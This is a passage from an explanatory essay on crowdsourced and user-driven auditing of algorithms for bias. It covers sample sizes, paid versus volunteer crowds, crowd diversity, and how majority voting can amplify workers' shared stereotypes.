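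Few explanations reasoned this way explicitly. Thirteen, from eight people, used a stereotype to defend a gap, and nine, from seven people, rejected a gap because it contradicted one. The 88 people who wrote usable explanations covered only 102 of the cases. Still, a bias audit depends on workers noticing stereotypes that they may share. The crowd gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even when the personas behaved implausibly alike. All 20 non-binary personas made their own name tag for a church class instead of taking a printed one, and the crowd ranked that case 276th out of 306. One participant said it "actually seems believable". Alexander and colleagues can't tell from their data why these cases ranked so low, but one plausible reason is that participants found the behaviour believable.

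It might help to ask workers whether membership of a group is a legitimate reason for the decision, as Alexander and colleagues suggest. For instance, workers could be asked whether they would want an agent to decide things for them based on their race. This question is about what an agent should be allowed to do, whereas many participants had been judging whether the pattern was accurate. Participants already seemed to consider legitimacy in cases involving race, where 21% of their explanations mentioned stereotyping or racism, compared with 7% for gender identity and 5% for political ideology. Nobody has yet tested whether the new wording changes the ranking.

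### Disparities and sample size

These participants judged gaps that the researchers had already calculated. Such gaps can't be seen in a single decision, just as one woman tagged "nurse" doesn't show a pattern. In the clinic scenario, 18 of the 20 Asian personas booked through the app, while all 40 Native American and Pacific Islander personas phoned. Phoning a clinic is sensible, so a worker who read those 40 decisions separately would object to none of them.

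Some patterns don't show up even when groups are compared within one scenario. Across 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. An agent with this pattern might regularly phone or text for a Native American user but fill in a form for a White user, leaving the Native American user with fewer records to support a refund or an appeal. The researchers found the pattern by classifying and counting the actions.

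For the job-candidate system, the developer has to compare how often the tagger gives insulting tags to each group, which takes many more photographs than judging a single tag.

Suppose workers would object to 10% of the tagger's outputs for Black candidates and 5% for White candidates. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level). The usual formula turns these two choices into the constants 0.84 and 1.96. The number of photographs needed in each group is

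(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

Two groups need 864 photographs. With five workers judging each photograph, the audit needs 4,320 judgments. At the earlier rate of a minute per photograph and $12 an hour, this costs $864 in wages.

The plan for the job-candidate system had 40 workers judge each of 60 photographs. That is 2,400 judgments, but they would be nearly useless for detecting disparities between groups. With 30 photographs in each group and a rate of 5% in one, the developer could reliably detect a higher rate in the other only if it were at least about 31%. Adding workers makes the verdict on each photograph more reliable, but the sample of photographs stays the same size. A developer looking for disparities should spread the judgments over many items, and one who wants to know how different groups of workers see a particular tag should concentrate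 them on a few.

Workers' mistakes increase the number of photographs an audit needs. If the combined verdict of five workers misses one in ten objectionable outputs and wrongly flags one in twenty harmless ones, each group needs about 870 photographs instead of 432.

Rare harms cost much more to measure. To distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, the developer needs about 4,670 photographs per group and 46,700 judgments. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000 photographs per group and 470,000 judgments, or roughly $94,000 in wages. If a tag appears in one photograph in a thousand, the developer must check about 3,000 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a tag appears in none of 300 photographs, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

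Some outputs are too serious to ignore even if they are rare. Shen and colleagues describe a programmer who uploaded his pictures to Google Photos and found that the app had labeled his Black friends "gorillas". He found the error without taking a random sample, and he didn't need to know how often it occurred to recognize that it was wrong.

### People who choose what to test

Shen and colleagues call this kind of work everyday algorithm auditing, in which people detect, question and come to understand a system's harmful behavior through ordinary use. Such an audit typically has four phases, though many end early or skip one. Somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, they propose and test explanations, and the system's owner may then fix it.

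Its main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. One company's team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it was captioning mosques and synagogues as "churches". A crowd judging captions of people for gender and racial bias would also have missed this, because it would not have seen any images of mosques or synagogues.

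Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, examined how users divide the work of an audit when nobody assigns it. They collected 17,984 tweets about four systems: Twitter's cropping tool; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labeled people's photographs, often offensively; Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old paintings and tended to make everyone look European; and the Apple Card, which some husbands said gave them far higher credit limits than their wives. They sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles and trained a classifier, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

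| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplying evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spreading information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

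Most of these people did very little. In the Twitter case, only 6% of the 10,160 participants posted more than once. Tweeting a test image takes about as little effort as a microtask, so short contributions can't be what limits a hired crowd. The difference is that Twitter users could read what others had found. Some uploaded tall images with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other to see which face the tool would keep. Others suggested ways to fix weaknesses in earlier tests, such as changing the order of the pictures. One proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, because a smile or a pair of glasses might have explained the result.

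The table also shows that few people need to make such suggestions. Proposals made up less than 6% of the tweets in the Twitter case and less than 1% in the others, where far more people supplied evidence or passed on news. An auditor could likewise pay a small group to think of tests and a large one to carry them out.

One weakness of user-led audits is that they depend heavily on attention. Twitter dropped its cropping algorithm after widespread publicity, but Portrait AI, which attracted little press, had only added an apology to its description by the time Li and colleagues wrote. A widely publicised suspicion can also be wrong. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card and found no unlawful discrimination against women, although some users and journalists rejected that conclusion. Testimonies from angry customers are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show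 how common the problem is, since nobody knows how many couples had no complaint.

### Giving one person a view of the whole

IndieLabel, a tool from Stanford University, combines short answers with open-ended exploration. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues gave it to 17 people without technical training, who used it to audit Perspective API, a model that publishers use to score the toxicity of comments. Each person first rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The tool compared these ratings with those of the people who had labeled Perspective's training data, and predicted how the new person would rate the rest of a large collection. The person then chose a topic, looked at where Perspective's scores differed from the predictions, picked out examples and wrote a report for the developer. An audit of several topics took about half an hour, according to Stanford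 HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

The 17 participants found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective was too lenient with veiled hate and too harsh on reclaimed slurs. Participants also disagreed with each other. Some thought a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was a problem only when used as an insult, while others wanted it gone altogether.

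Rating 20 comments is a microtask. Participants made their discoveries later, when they chose which topic to open based on how those comments related to their own lives. A predicted rating can be wrong, so an apparent disagreement between a participant and Perspective may only be a prediction error. Participants could reduce this risk by rating more comments. Lam, Pan and colleagues have since announced, in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, that Stanford's researchers released a public prototype with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

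A competition pays people directly for their hypotheses. In autumn 2023, an American university invited its students and staff to find prompts that would make a generative AI tool produce biased output, with a top prize of $1,000. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 75 valid entries from 52 participants. One participant asked ChatGPT for ten love stories and got no gay couples. Another asked for pictures of academics at a conference, then at a computer science conference, then winning awards. Women appeared in the first pictures, fewer appeared in the next and none appeared in the last.

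Each entry came with a screenshot, which shows only that the tool responded that way once. Guo and colleagues therefore turned 66 of the entries into standard prompts and ran them repeatedly on nine language models. They counted 53 (80%) as reproducible, covering eight types of bias, from gender and disability to language and politics. The test was lenient. A prompt with two options passed if at least one model favored the same option more than 70% of the time, and a free-text prompt passed if any of the nine models gave one biased response. The 80% is therefore best read as the share of entries worth investigating further, which is still impressive for people with no special training in AI.

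However, the participants all belonged to a university, so they did not represent the general public, and some drew on their own knowledge. One participant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about subjects they understood better than "surface level internet stuff" so they could notice when an answer gave only one side of a story. A microtask for the general public does not use such knowledge unless the auditor happens to ask about it.

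### Which parts of an audit can be split

People without training can judge prepared material in short tasks. They can say what they see in a photograph, whether a tag is acceptable for a stated purpose, and which of two cases is worse. They can also collect evidence for somebody else's hypothesis, for example by running a competition entry 20 times and recording the results. These tasks are easy to split among workers because no answer depends on another.

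Inventing hypotheses is hard to divide up, because a good test often depends on the previous result. Disparities must be counted first, but the result can then be given to the crowd as a new item, as Alexander and colleagues did. The first premise therefore holds for much of the judging in an audit, but not for the whole audit.

For the job-candidate system, the developer could start by paying a dozen people, including job seekers and recruiters, to spend an afternoon testing the tagger. They would upload photographs they chose themselves, see what the others had found and suggest what to try next. The developer would then assemble matched photographs to test the best suggestions, and use a program to count the tags. The crowd would judge individual tags and the gaps between groups only after these steps. The afternoon session isn't a microtask, and it adds cost and time. But if nobody thinks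 to upload a photograph of a woman in a headscarf, the crowd won't see how the tagger describes one.

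## Volunteers, paid workers and the public they stand for

The definition of a microtask mentions volunteers, but Barlas and colleagues and Alexander and colleagues both used paid crowds. Ibáñez and colleagues treat paid and unpaid crowds as working in much the same way, since in both many people answer separately and a majority vote often decides the result. Whether the crowd is paid matters more for the second premise, that a suitably diverse crowd can stand in for society. Paid and unpaid projects attract different people, so an auditor's choice between them partly determines which members of the public are heard.

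### Finding and keeping a crowd

Volunteers usually have to hear about a project and care about its subject. Healthy Gulf, an environmental group on the US Gulf coast, wanted people to look for signs of wetland loss in aerial photographs of Louisiana. It advertised through emails, webinars, social media, a conference and citizen-science websites. Its first set of photographs attracted 835 volunteers, most of them over seven months. It also hired 156 Mechanical Turk workers within one month to look at the same photographs. It paid each worker $1.30, or about $200 in total before the platform's fee (Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2022, *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*).

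Unpaid volunteers still need support. The Engine Room's *Microtasking*, a guide based on interviews with people who had worked on seven public-interest projects, recommends having one person to attract volunteers, another to answer their questions, and a third to explain what the data is for. Most volunteers give no more than five or ten minutes a week. At Fairplay Alliance, which used volunteers to extract data from contracts, most were very active for four to six weeks, and competition between them extended this period only slightly.

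A few volunteers become far more committed than a paid worker is likely to be. People who first labeled photographs for Healthy Gulf later helped develop a project on oil spills in Nigeria. A group like that would be valuable for repeated audits of an image tagger, but a developer with a contract to sign may not have time to build one.

Paid platforms also give the auditor much more control over who takes part, because they keep profiles of their members. Many volunteer projects collect no personal data, and the rest typically ask only for an email address, so as not to put people off. Their organizers often can't tell whether the crowd is diverse, let alone make it more so.

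Screening paid workers can, however, exclude part of the public. Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, recruited Americans on Prolific who had completed at least 100 tasks, had an approval rate of at least 95%, and used a desktop computer. These requirements are sensible for a job that involves editing a spreadsheet, but in an audit they would exclude newcomers to online work and anyone who has only a phone. A table of the crowd's age, sex and ethnicity wouldn't show that these people were missing.

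### The same task, paid and unpaid

The best-known comparison of volunteers and paid workers comes from astronomy. In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers look at graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days and mark brief dips, which may mean that a planet has passed in front of the star. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave 356 Mechanical Turk workers graphs that volunteers had already examined. Some of the graphs contained artificial dips, so the researchers knew the right answers for those. They randomly assigned the workers to one of three payment schemes. Workers earned between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour on average, depending on the scheme.

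| Group | Seconds per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 50 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Paid per mark | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Paid per graph | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Paid per minute | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Overall, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and apparently faster, though the speeds aren't strictly comparable because the volunteers used a different interface that sometimes asked extra questions. On the hardest graphs, a larger share of marks was correct among volunteers than among workers paid per mark or per graph. This may be because Planet Hunters has a core of keen amateur astronomers.

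The payment scheme also affected what people reported. Workers paid per mark made 1.9 marks per graph, against about 1.4 in the other two paid groups, and were the least accurate. Mao and colleagues suspected that such workers might "see" more dips without being consciously dishonest. An auditor who paid for each stereotype found could expect the same problem, so paying for time or for each photograph judged is safer.

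Healthy Gulf's volunteers were much more accurate than its paid workers. The volunteers' majority vote matched the experts' answer for 89.6% of the first set of photographs, compared with 70.4% for the workers. Answering "no" every time would have scored 67.1%, so the paid labels added very little. The volunteers had cast about nine times as many votes per photograph, but they still scored 86.5% when Gandhi and colleagues counted only as many volunteer votes as paid ones.

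This was an analysis of old data rather than an experiment. The flat fee of $1.30 may explain part of the gap, because a worker earned the same for one careless answer as for 387 careful ones. In a second set of photographs, experts checked only the cases on which the two groups disagreed, and agreed with the volunteers 74.6% of the time. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 75.9% of those photographs, so this result is not clear evidence that the volunteers were more accurate.

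Wallace and colleagues removed some of these differences by studying both groups on one website over the same few weeks in 2023. The site, Drafty, is a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. The researchers checked 341 edits by ordinary visitors and 340 by workers from Prolific, and found that 96% of the visitors' edits were correct, compared with 76% of the workers'. The gap was widest for the year a professor joined a university (94% against 50%) and also large for the professor's field of research (96% against 63%). Higher pay didn't improve accuracy. Workers paid $8, $12 and $16 an hour were right 79%, 76% and 73% of the time, differences small enough to be chance.

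The visitors reported knowing more about computer science than the paid workers did, and they could edit whatever they liked, while the paid workers had to add a missing professor from a university the researchers had chosen. A visitor who corrects a former supervisor's entry is very likely to get it right, and a visitor who doesn't know the answer can leave the cell alone.

Self-selection therefore helps volunteers to be accurate, but it also makes them unrepresentative. People who care enough to edit a professor's entry without pay are the better source on where the professor studied. They may be a poor guide to what the public thinks of a photo tagger, because their interest in the subject may go with unusual opinions about it. All three comparisons measured accuracy on questions with right answers, so none shows whether volunteers or paid workers come closer to the public's view of a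 stereotype.

### A few people do most of the work

Volunteers also contribute very unevenly. Greenpeace told The Engine Room that about 10% of the 30,000 users of its deforestation project made 90% of the contributions. On average, each of the most active 3,000 contributed about 81 times as much as each of the others. A standard measure of such unevenness squares each person's share of the work, adds up the squares and divides one by the total. By this measure, the 30,000 users were equivalent to at most 3,700 people contributing equally.

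When a few volunteers do most of the work, it may not matter much for spotting deforestation. Greenpeace required 30 confirmations for each piece of land, and if 27 of them came from its most active users, their experience could well make the result better. In an audit of opinions, the same pattern would give a tenth of the crowd nine-tenths of the votes. The auditor can limit how many items each person judges, as the plan for the job-candidate system does by limiting each worker to ten photographs. A volunteer project that did this would lose much of its labor, because enthusiasts do most of the work.

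Public chatbot comparison sites use volunteer microtasks to evaluate AI. On LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed chatbots. The visitor votes for the better answer and then learns the chatbots' names. The site ranks the chatbots from these votes with the kind of statistical model that Alexander and colleagues used for their cases of bias. The French government's compar:IA works in much the same way, with an emphasis on the French language.

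These sites show that many people will judge AI outputs without pay if the task is short and they get something in return, here two free answers to their own question. However, the voters are people who already use chatbots and have heard of the site, and they choose the questions as well as the winners. If most of them ask about programming, the ranking will mainly reflect how well chatbots help programmers. A chatbot could treat asylum seekers terribly without affecting its position, because few voters would ask about that.

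Open voting is also easy to distort. Suppose two equally good chatbots have split 1,000 honest votes evenly. If supporters of one add 100 votes for it, its share rises to 54.5% and its score becomes 20% higher than its rival's. Hiding the chatbots' names makes this harder, but someone who recognizes a chatbot by its style can still vote for it every time. A site can require accounts, limit votes per person and discard suspicious patterns. Each extra demand will probably drive away some honest volunteers, and Wallace and colleagues advise public projects not to require accounts. Paid platforms are less vulnerable because the auditor decides how many people take part and how often.

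### Visible and less visible diversity

The framework's diversity factors include visible traits, such as age, and less visible ones, such as values. A developer can usually fill quotas for the visible traits from a platform's records, but often has to ask workers about the others. The two kinds are connected, so a quota for age may also change the crowd's average income or its familiarity with computers.

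Less visible traits can affect the verdict too. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked people how fair it was to use various facts about a defendant when deciding bail. Political views and personal experience of bail decisions both influenced the answers. For example, people who had attended a bail hearing tended to think it less fair to use a defendant's juvenile record. A crowd with perfect quotas for age, sex and ethnicity could therefore still give a lopsided verdict if it leaned heavily towards one political side or included nobody with experience of bail decisions.

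The evidence on what happens when such people work together comes mainly from *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 90 crowd workers judged which predictors, meaning pieces of information such as a person's age, a program should use to forecast reoffending. The researchers divided the workers among three conditions that differed in the make-up of the group. Workers could give their views in private and also discuss them in a structured way. Participants in more diverse groups agreed more often with the majority vote.

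This result is ambiguous, although supporters of diverse crowds cite it. People who hear from others unlike themselves may drop poorly considered opinions, which would make a diverse group's verdict steadier. But they may also give way to the majority, and then discussion hides the disagreement that the auditor recruited a diverse crowd to find. Agreement doesn't show that the majority was right or that it matched public opinion. In an ordinary microtask audit, the workers never talk to each other, so the effect might not appear at all.

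A survey about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, gives somewhat better support. In *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data* (2021), equal numbers of Black and white respondents predicted whether real defendants would reoffend. Their predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys but considerably fairer by a measure called equalized odds. It requires that defendants who don't reoffend be wrongly labeled risky at the same rate in both races, and that those who do reoffend be wrongly labeled safe at the same rate.

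The researchers had also changed the defendants, giving each respondent a set balanced by race and by whether the person had reoffended, so the result can't be attributed to the mix of respondents alone. They deliberately made half of the crowd Black, several times the share in the American population. If the mix did help, it helped by giving more weight to people whom such programs have been accused of treating unfairly.

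Fairness judgments also depend on how information is presented, not only on who takes part. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that gender, education and the way they visualized the information all affected the answers of 80 online participants. An auditor who balances the crowd but changes the layout halfway through could easily confuse the effects of the two.

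The worker's profile matters even less if a machine makes the judgment. Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025), in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, a review of 12 years of research on crowdsourcing, describe growing concern that workers use language models to complete their tasks. If forty workers paste the same photograph into the same chatbot, they will give roughly the same opinion, even if the group meets every quota.

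### A crowd that matches the census

Suppose the developer of the job-candidate system recruits 240 workers who match the census exactly in age, sex and ethnicity. The tagger works well for most faces but attaches words such as "injured" and "scary" to people with facial scars. If 1% of the population has such scars, two or three of the workers will have them. Each photograph goes to 40 workers, so about two-thirds of the photographs will not reach a worker who has them.

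Workers without scars may object on behalf of people who have them. Most people can see that "scary" is a cruel word to show a recruiter, but "injured" is harder to judge. Someone without a scar may consider it accurate and even sympathetic, while an applicant whose burns healed 20 years ago may know how quickly an interviewer turns from the job to the accident. The bail study suggests that such experience can change people's judgment, so an auditor can't assume that the rest of the crowd would judge the word as people with scars do.

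The overseers' promise to act if more than a quarter of any group of at least 40 workers objects wouldn't help either, because the audit would include only two or three workers with scars. Giving them extra weight in the total would make the result depend on those two or three people. To find 40 by chance, the developer would have to screen about 4,000 workers. At one minute each and $12 an hour, this would cost $800, more than the $480 in wages for the whole audit. Recruiting through a charity for people with facial differences would probably be cheaper, but its members are also self-selected and may be more politically active than others with scars.

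One reply is that society includes people whom the algorithm doesn't affect, and they have a legitimate say. Employers, for example, want useful information about candidates, and a crowd made up only of rejected applicants would represent society no better than a crowd with none. This is a good reason to recruit both affected and unaffected people, provided the developer reports the two groups' verdicts separately, as with the tag "cleaner", and explains which verdict determined the decision.

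So a diverse crowd can represent society in the sense that it supplies opinions the developer would otherwise miss, but its percentages don't estimate what the whole public thinks, as those from a random sample would. Even a perfect sample of the public could leave out nearly everyone who would suffer from a particular error. The second premise holds only in the first, weaker sense, and only if the auditor works out who might be harmed before choosing the quotas.

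Crowds that stand in for society may also need to answer broader questions than those in most microtasks. Quinn's *Public Input Could Make AI Fairer, Glasgow Study Finds* describes workshops where researchers led by the University of Glasgow invited 17 people without AI expertise to audit two tools, one for healthcare and one for education. The researchers had planned to concentrate on harms, but the participants wanted to record benefits too, and they felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a tool. Rahwan's social contract is about this kind of trade-off between benefits and harms. If crowd workers can only object to tags, they can't say that a mildly annoying tag is worth keeping because it helps blind recruiters.

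### Is unpaid scrutiny fair?

A company that profits from an algorithm ought to pay for checking it. If it invites the public to find faults for free, it gets a better product without paying testers, and the volunteers receive only thanks. This objection to unpaid auditing is stronger when the work is upsetting, as auditing a tagging algorithm can be.

Defenders of volunteering can reply that nobody has to take part and that many people enjoy it, learn something, meet others with the same interests and help a cause they believe in. This is convincing for Healthy Gulf, whose volunteers were helping to document the loss of a coastline, but much less so for a software company. Wallace and colleagues asked 121 paid and unpaid contributors to choose repeatedly between hypothetical tasks. Both groups strongly disliked requests from for-profit companies, so a company that asks for free help may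 not get much.

Audits that the public starts have a better defense. The Twitter users who tested the site's cropping tool chose their own questions and published what they found. Had Twitter hired them, it could have decided what they tested and perhaps kept the results private. Their independence was valuable, and it would be odd to call the audit exploitative when the company didn't control it. But this defense doesn't cover a company that hands its testing to the public.

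Unpaid work also affects who can take part, since not everyone has time to spare. Gandhi and colleagues note that citizen-science volunteers are overwhelmingly white and educated, whereas Mechanical Turk workers are about as diverse as internet users in general. The rate of pay may also matter. In the survey by Wallace and colleagues, half of the workers hired at $16 an hour used earnings from this kind of work to help cover their bills, compared with 18% of those hired at $8. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an auditor who wants to hear from people short of money should pay more, even if accuracy stays the same.

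Payment can be unfair too. Mao and colleagues deliberately offered less than the $6 an hour that experienced workers then considered reasonable, to study when and why people would stop working. The developer of the job-candidate system has no such reason to underpay, and replacing the workers with volunteers would save very little compared with the cost of spending months recruiting them. A fair rule would be for a company to pay for any judging it assigns, and to leave unpaid scrutiny to people who choose their own questions and can publish the answers.

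## Worker quality when there is no answer key

When workers copy figures from receipts, the company paying them can check their work by comparing a sample of their answers with the receipts. Nobody can look up whether "scary" is an acceptable tag for a man with a scar, so the auditor has to decide what counts as good work before trying to measure it.

Quality can mean care, accuracy or reasoned judgment. A worker takes care by reading the question, looking at the item and answering honestly. Accuracy means giving the right answer, so it applies only when one exists, as when a tagger puts "beard" on a clean-shaven face. Where there is no right answer, two workers can disagree and still show equally well-reasoned judgment if each bases the verdict on relevant considerations, such as what a recruiter would conclude from the tag, and treats similar cases alike.

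Care, accuracy and reasoned judgment don't always go together. A worker who clicks at random will get about half of yes-or-no questions right. A careful worker who spots every misplaced "beard" label may still approve the label "cleaner" because the woman in the photograph looks like one. The claim that untrained people can judge an algorithm is mostly about reasoned judgment, but researchers developed the standard checks on crowd work to measure care and accuracy.

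### What the usual checks measure

Careless work is an old problem. Oppenlaender and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which almost half of the responses from Mechanical Turk workers were uninformative, such as empty responses or text copied from elsewhere.

An attention check is an instruction that only an attentive reader will follow, such as "select 'disagree' on this line". It measures care at only one moment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik points out that people's attention lapses even when they watch Netflix, so one failed check doesn't make somebody's answers worthless. Passing is also weaker evidence of care than it used to be. According to Oppenlaender and colleagues, crowd workers have seen so many of these checks that they notice them more reliably than other research participants do.

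Auditors can also mix in questions with known answers, often called gold questions. These measure workers' accuracy, and easy ones also measure how careful workers are. They work well in fact-checking, where experts' verdicts can serve as the answer key. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of judgments from lay workers on whether statements were true and found that the workers often agreed with the experts.

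For the job-candidate system, some answers are known in advance because the developer's standard forbids tags that guess at a candidate's job. The tag "accountant" under a portrait breaks that standard, regardless of a worker's opinion. But if the developer used "glamorous" as a gold question and dismissed everyone who gave the wrong answer, the test would measure whether workers agree with the developer.

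The auditor can also use redundancy as a check, by comparing several workers' answers to the same item. This directly measures only agreement. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) notes that treating the most common answer as correct requires assuming that workers are usually right.

A simple majority vote also gives every worker's answer equal weight. Statistical models can instead weight answers by each worker's estimated reliability. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) traces these models to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. The basic version starts with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority's. It estimates each worker's error rate against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the workers who look reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Later versions allow for difficult items and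 workers who make similar mistakes.

For a yes-or-no question, if workers err independently, the best weight for a worker who is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first vote counts more than five times as much. Someone who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

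This makes sense if the auditor estimates p from questions with known answers. Without them, the program can score workers only by how well their answers match everyone else's. A worker who keeps objecting to tags that others accept will look unreliable, and the program may discount or even reverse those objections, which would automate the habit of discarding workers who disagree with the majority.

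### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose five workers judge a tag that clearly breaks the developer's standard, and each has the same probability p of noticing. If they decide independently, the probability that at least three of them notice is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms cover the cases where three, four or all five workers are right. There are ten ways to choose three workers from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five.

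If the workers only make occasional careless slips, p might be 0.7. The three terms are then 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If instead six in ten people on the platform share a stereotype and see "cleaner" as plain description, a randomly chosen worker is right only 40% of the time. The terms fall to 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single worker. With 25 workers, the figures become 98% and 15%. Adding workers helps to cancel out careless errors, because different people make them on different items, but it makes the majority more likely to reflect a shared prejudice.

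Workers' average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose they are right about ordinary tags 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time about the fifth of tags that touch on a common stereotype. Their average is still 70%, so on a mixed set of gold questions they would score the same as workers who are 70% accurate on every tag. But a majority vote of five would be right 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the uniformly accurate workers, and adding more workers would never raise it to 81%. A very large crowd would get nearly all the ordinary tags right but nearly all the stereotyped ones wrong, and those are the tags the audit is meant to find.

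*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule. As a crowd grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that something the voters have in common pushes them below 50% accuracy. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a crowd of n is worth, judged by how much its share of correct votes varies:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two workers' errors. In the example it is about 0.19, so 40 workers are worth about five.

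Voting can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose each worker has a 55% chance of calling a man from one group threatening and a 45% chance for a man from another. A majority of five would do so 59% and 41% of the time, and a majority of 25 would do so 69% and 31% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 19 and then 39. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why this happens when workers lean the same way, and call majority voting in such crowds "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". They also prove that a large crowd will converge on the true difference between the groups if it has enough reliable workers. If the reliable workers are right 70% of the time and the others might always be wrong, more than 71% of the crowd must be reliable.

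Individual prejudices matter less if they push ratings in opposite directions. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) considers how mentioning a group, such as gay people, affects whether workers judge a comment to be toxic. If the mention raises some workers' ratings and lowers others' by the same amount on average, it adds error but no bias, and a larger crowd will average the error out. If it shifts most workers' ratings the same way, the bias affects every comment that mentions the group.

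All these calculations assume that an answer can be right. When the standard doesn't determine a right answer, a larger crowd only gives a more precise estimate of what people like its members think, including their prejudices. Some participants in the study by Alexander and colleagues accepted gaps that matched a stereotype because of that match, and recruiting more people like them would only have produced a more precise estimate of that view.

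### Lay auditors and 13 public systems

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tried to measure reasoned judgment more directly. They recruited adults on Prolific, showed them a three-minute video about bias in AI, and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about why AI systems can become biased and one about the possible consequences. Anyone who answered either question wrong could not continue. The wrong options included "computers crashing", so the questions tested attention more than the ability to judge an algorithm.

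Those who passed worked through an example about hiring, with sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker. Each then audited up to three of 13 systems, which the researchers had based on real government uses of AI. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how risky a mistake by the system would be. They also marked which groups it might harm, chose which group its designers should put first, and considered what the system might overlook.

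The paper gives different numbers of participants. Its demographic table covers 130 people, while the main analysis covers 110, who made three ratings each (330 in total). The other 20 presumably failed the screening or dropped out. The percentages for age, sex and ethnicity therefore describe a somewhat larger group than the one whose judgments the researchers analyzed. One regression uses only 107 people, probably because some answers were missing.

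Jackson and colleagues tested whether participants could tell dangerous systems from harmless ones by comparing their ratings with severity codes from 1 to 5. The researchers call the codes expert assessments, but they assigned the codes themselves. Twelve of the 13 systems have both ratings and codes, while the one that personalizes students' coursework has neither.

| System | Research team's severity code | Participants' average risk rating |
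|---|---|---|
| Immigration fraud detection | 5 | 4.34 |
| Sex differences in opioid side effects | 5 | 4.00 |
| Housing allocation | 5 | 3.86 |
| Industrial pollution | 4 | 3.91 |
| Covid vaccine distribution | 4 | 3.87 |
| Urban air quality | 4 | 3.61 |
| Misinformation on social media | 3 | 3.92 |
| Forest fire risk | 3 | 3.86 |
| Student enrollment forecasts | 2 | 3.71 |
| Student performance monitoring | 2 | 3.22 |
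| Renewable energy production | 2 | 3.13 |
| Evaluation of teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |

Participants clearly distinguished the extremes, rating immigration fraud detection 1.2 points riskier than renewable energy production. That is sensible, since a mistake in fraud detection could get somebody wrongly deported. But nine of the 12 averages fall between 3.6 and 4.0. With about 27 ratings per system, each average has a margin of error of roughly a third of a point either way, so most of those nine are hard to tell apart.

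Participants' ratings rose with the team's codes, but only by 0.14 points per step. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between code and average rating is about 0.5. The main exception is the system for evaluating teaching materials, which the team gave its lowest code and participants rated joint second-riskiest. Without that system, the correlation is about 0.75.

It is hard to say who was right about this system. The team justified its code by calling the system low-risk content tagging, but its own description mentioned assessing and standardizing materials across schools, which a parent might reasonably worry about. The comparison therefore shows that lay people broadly agree with one group of academics about severity, but not which of them judges better when they differ.

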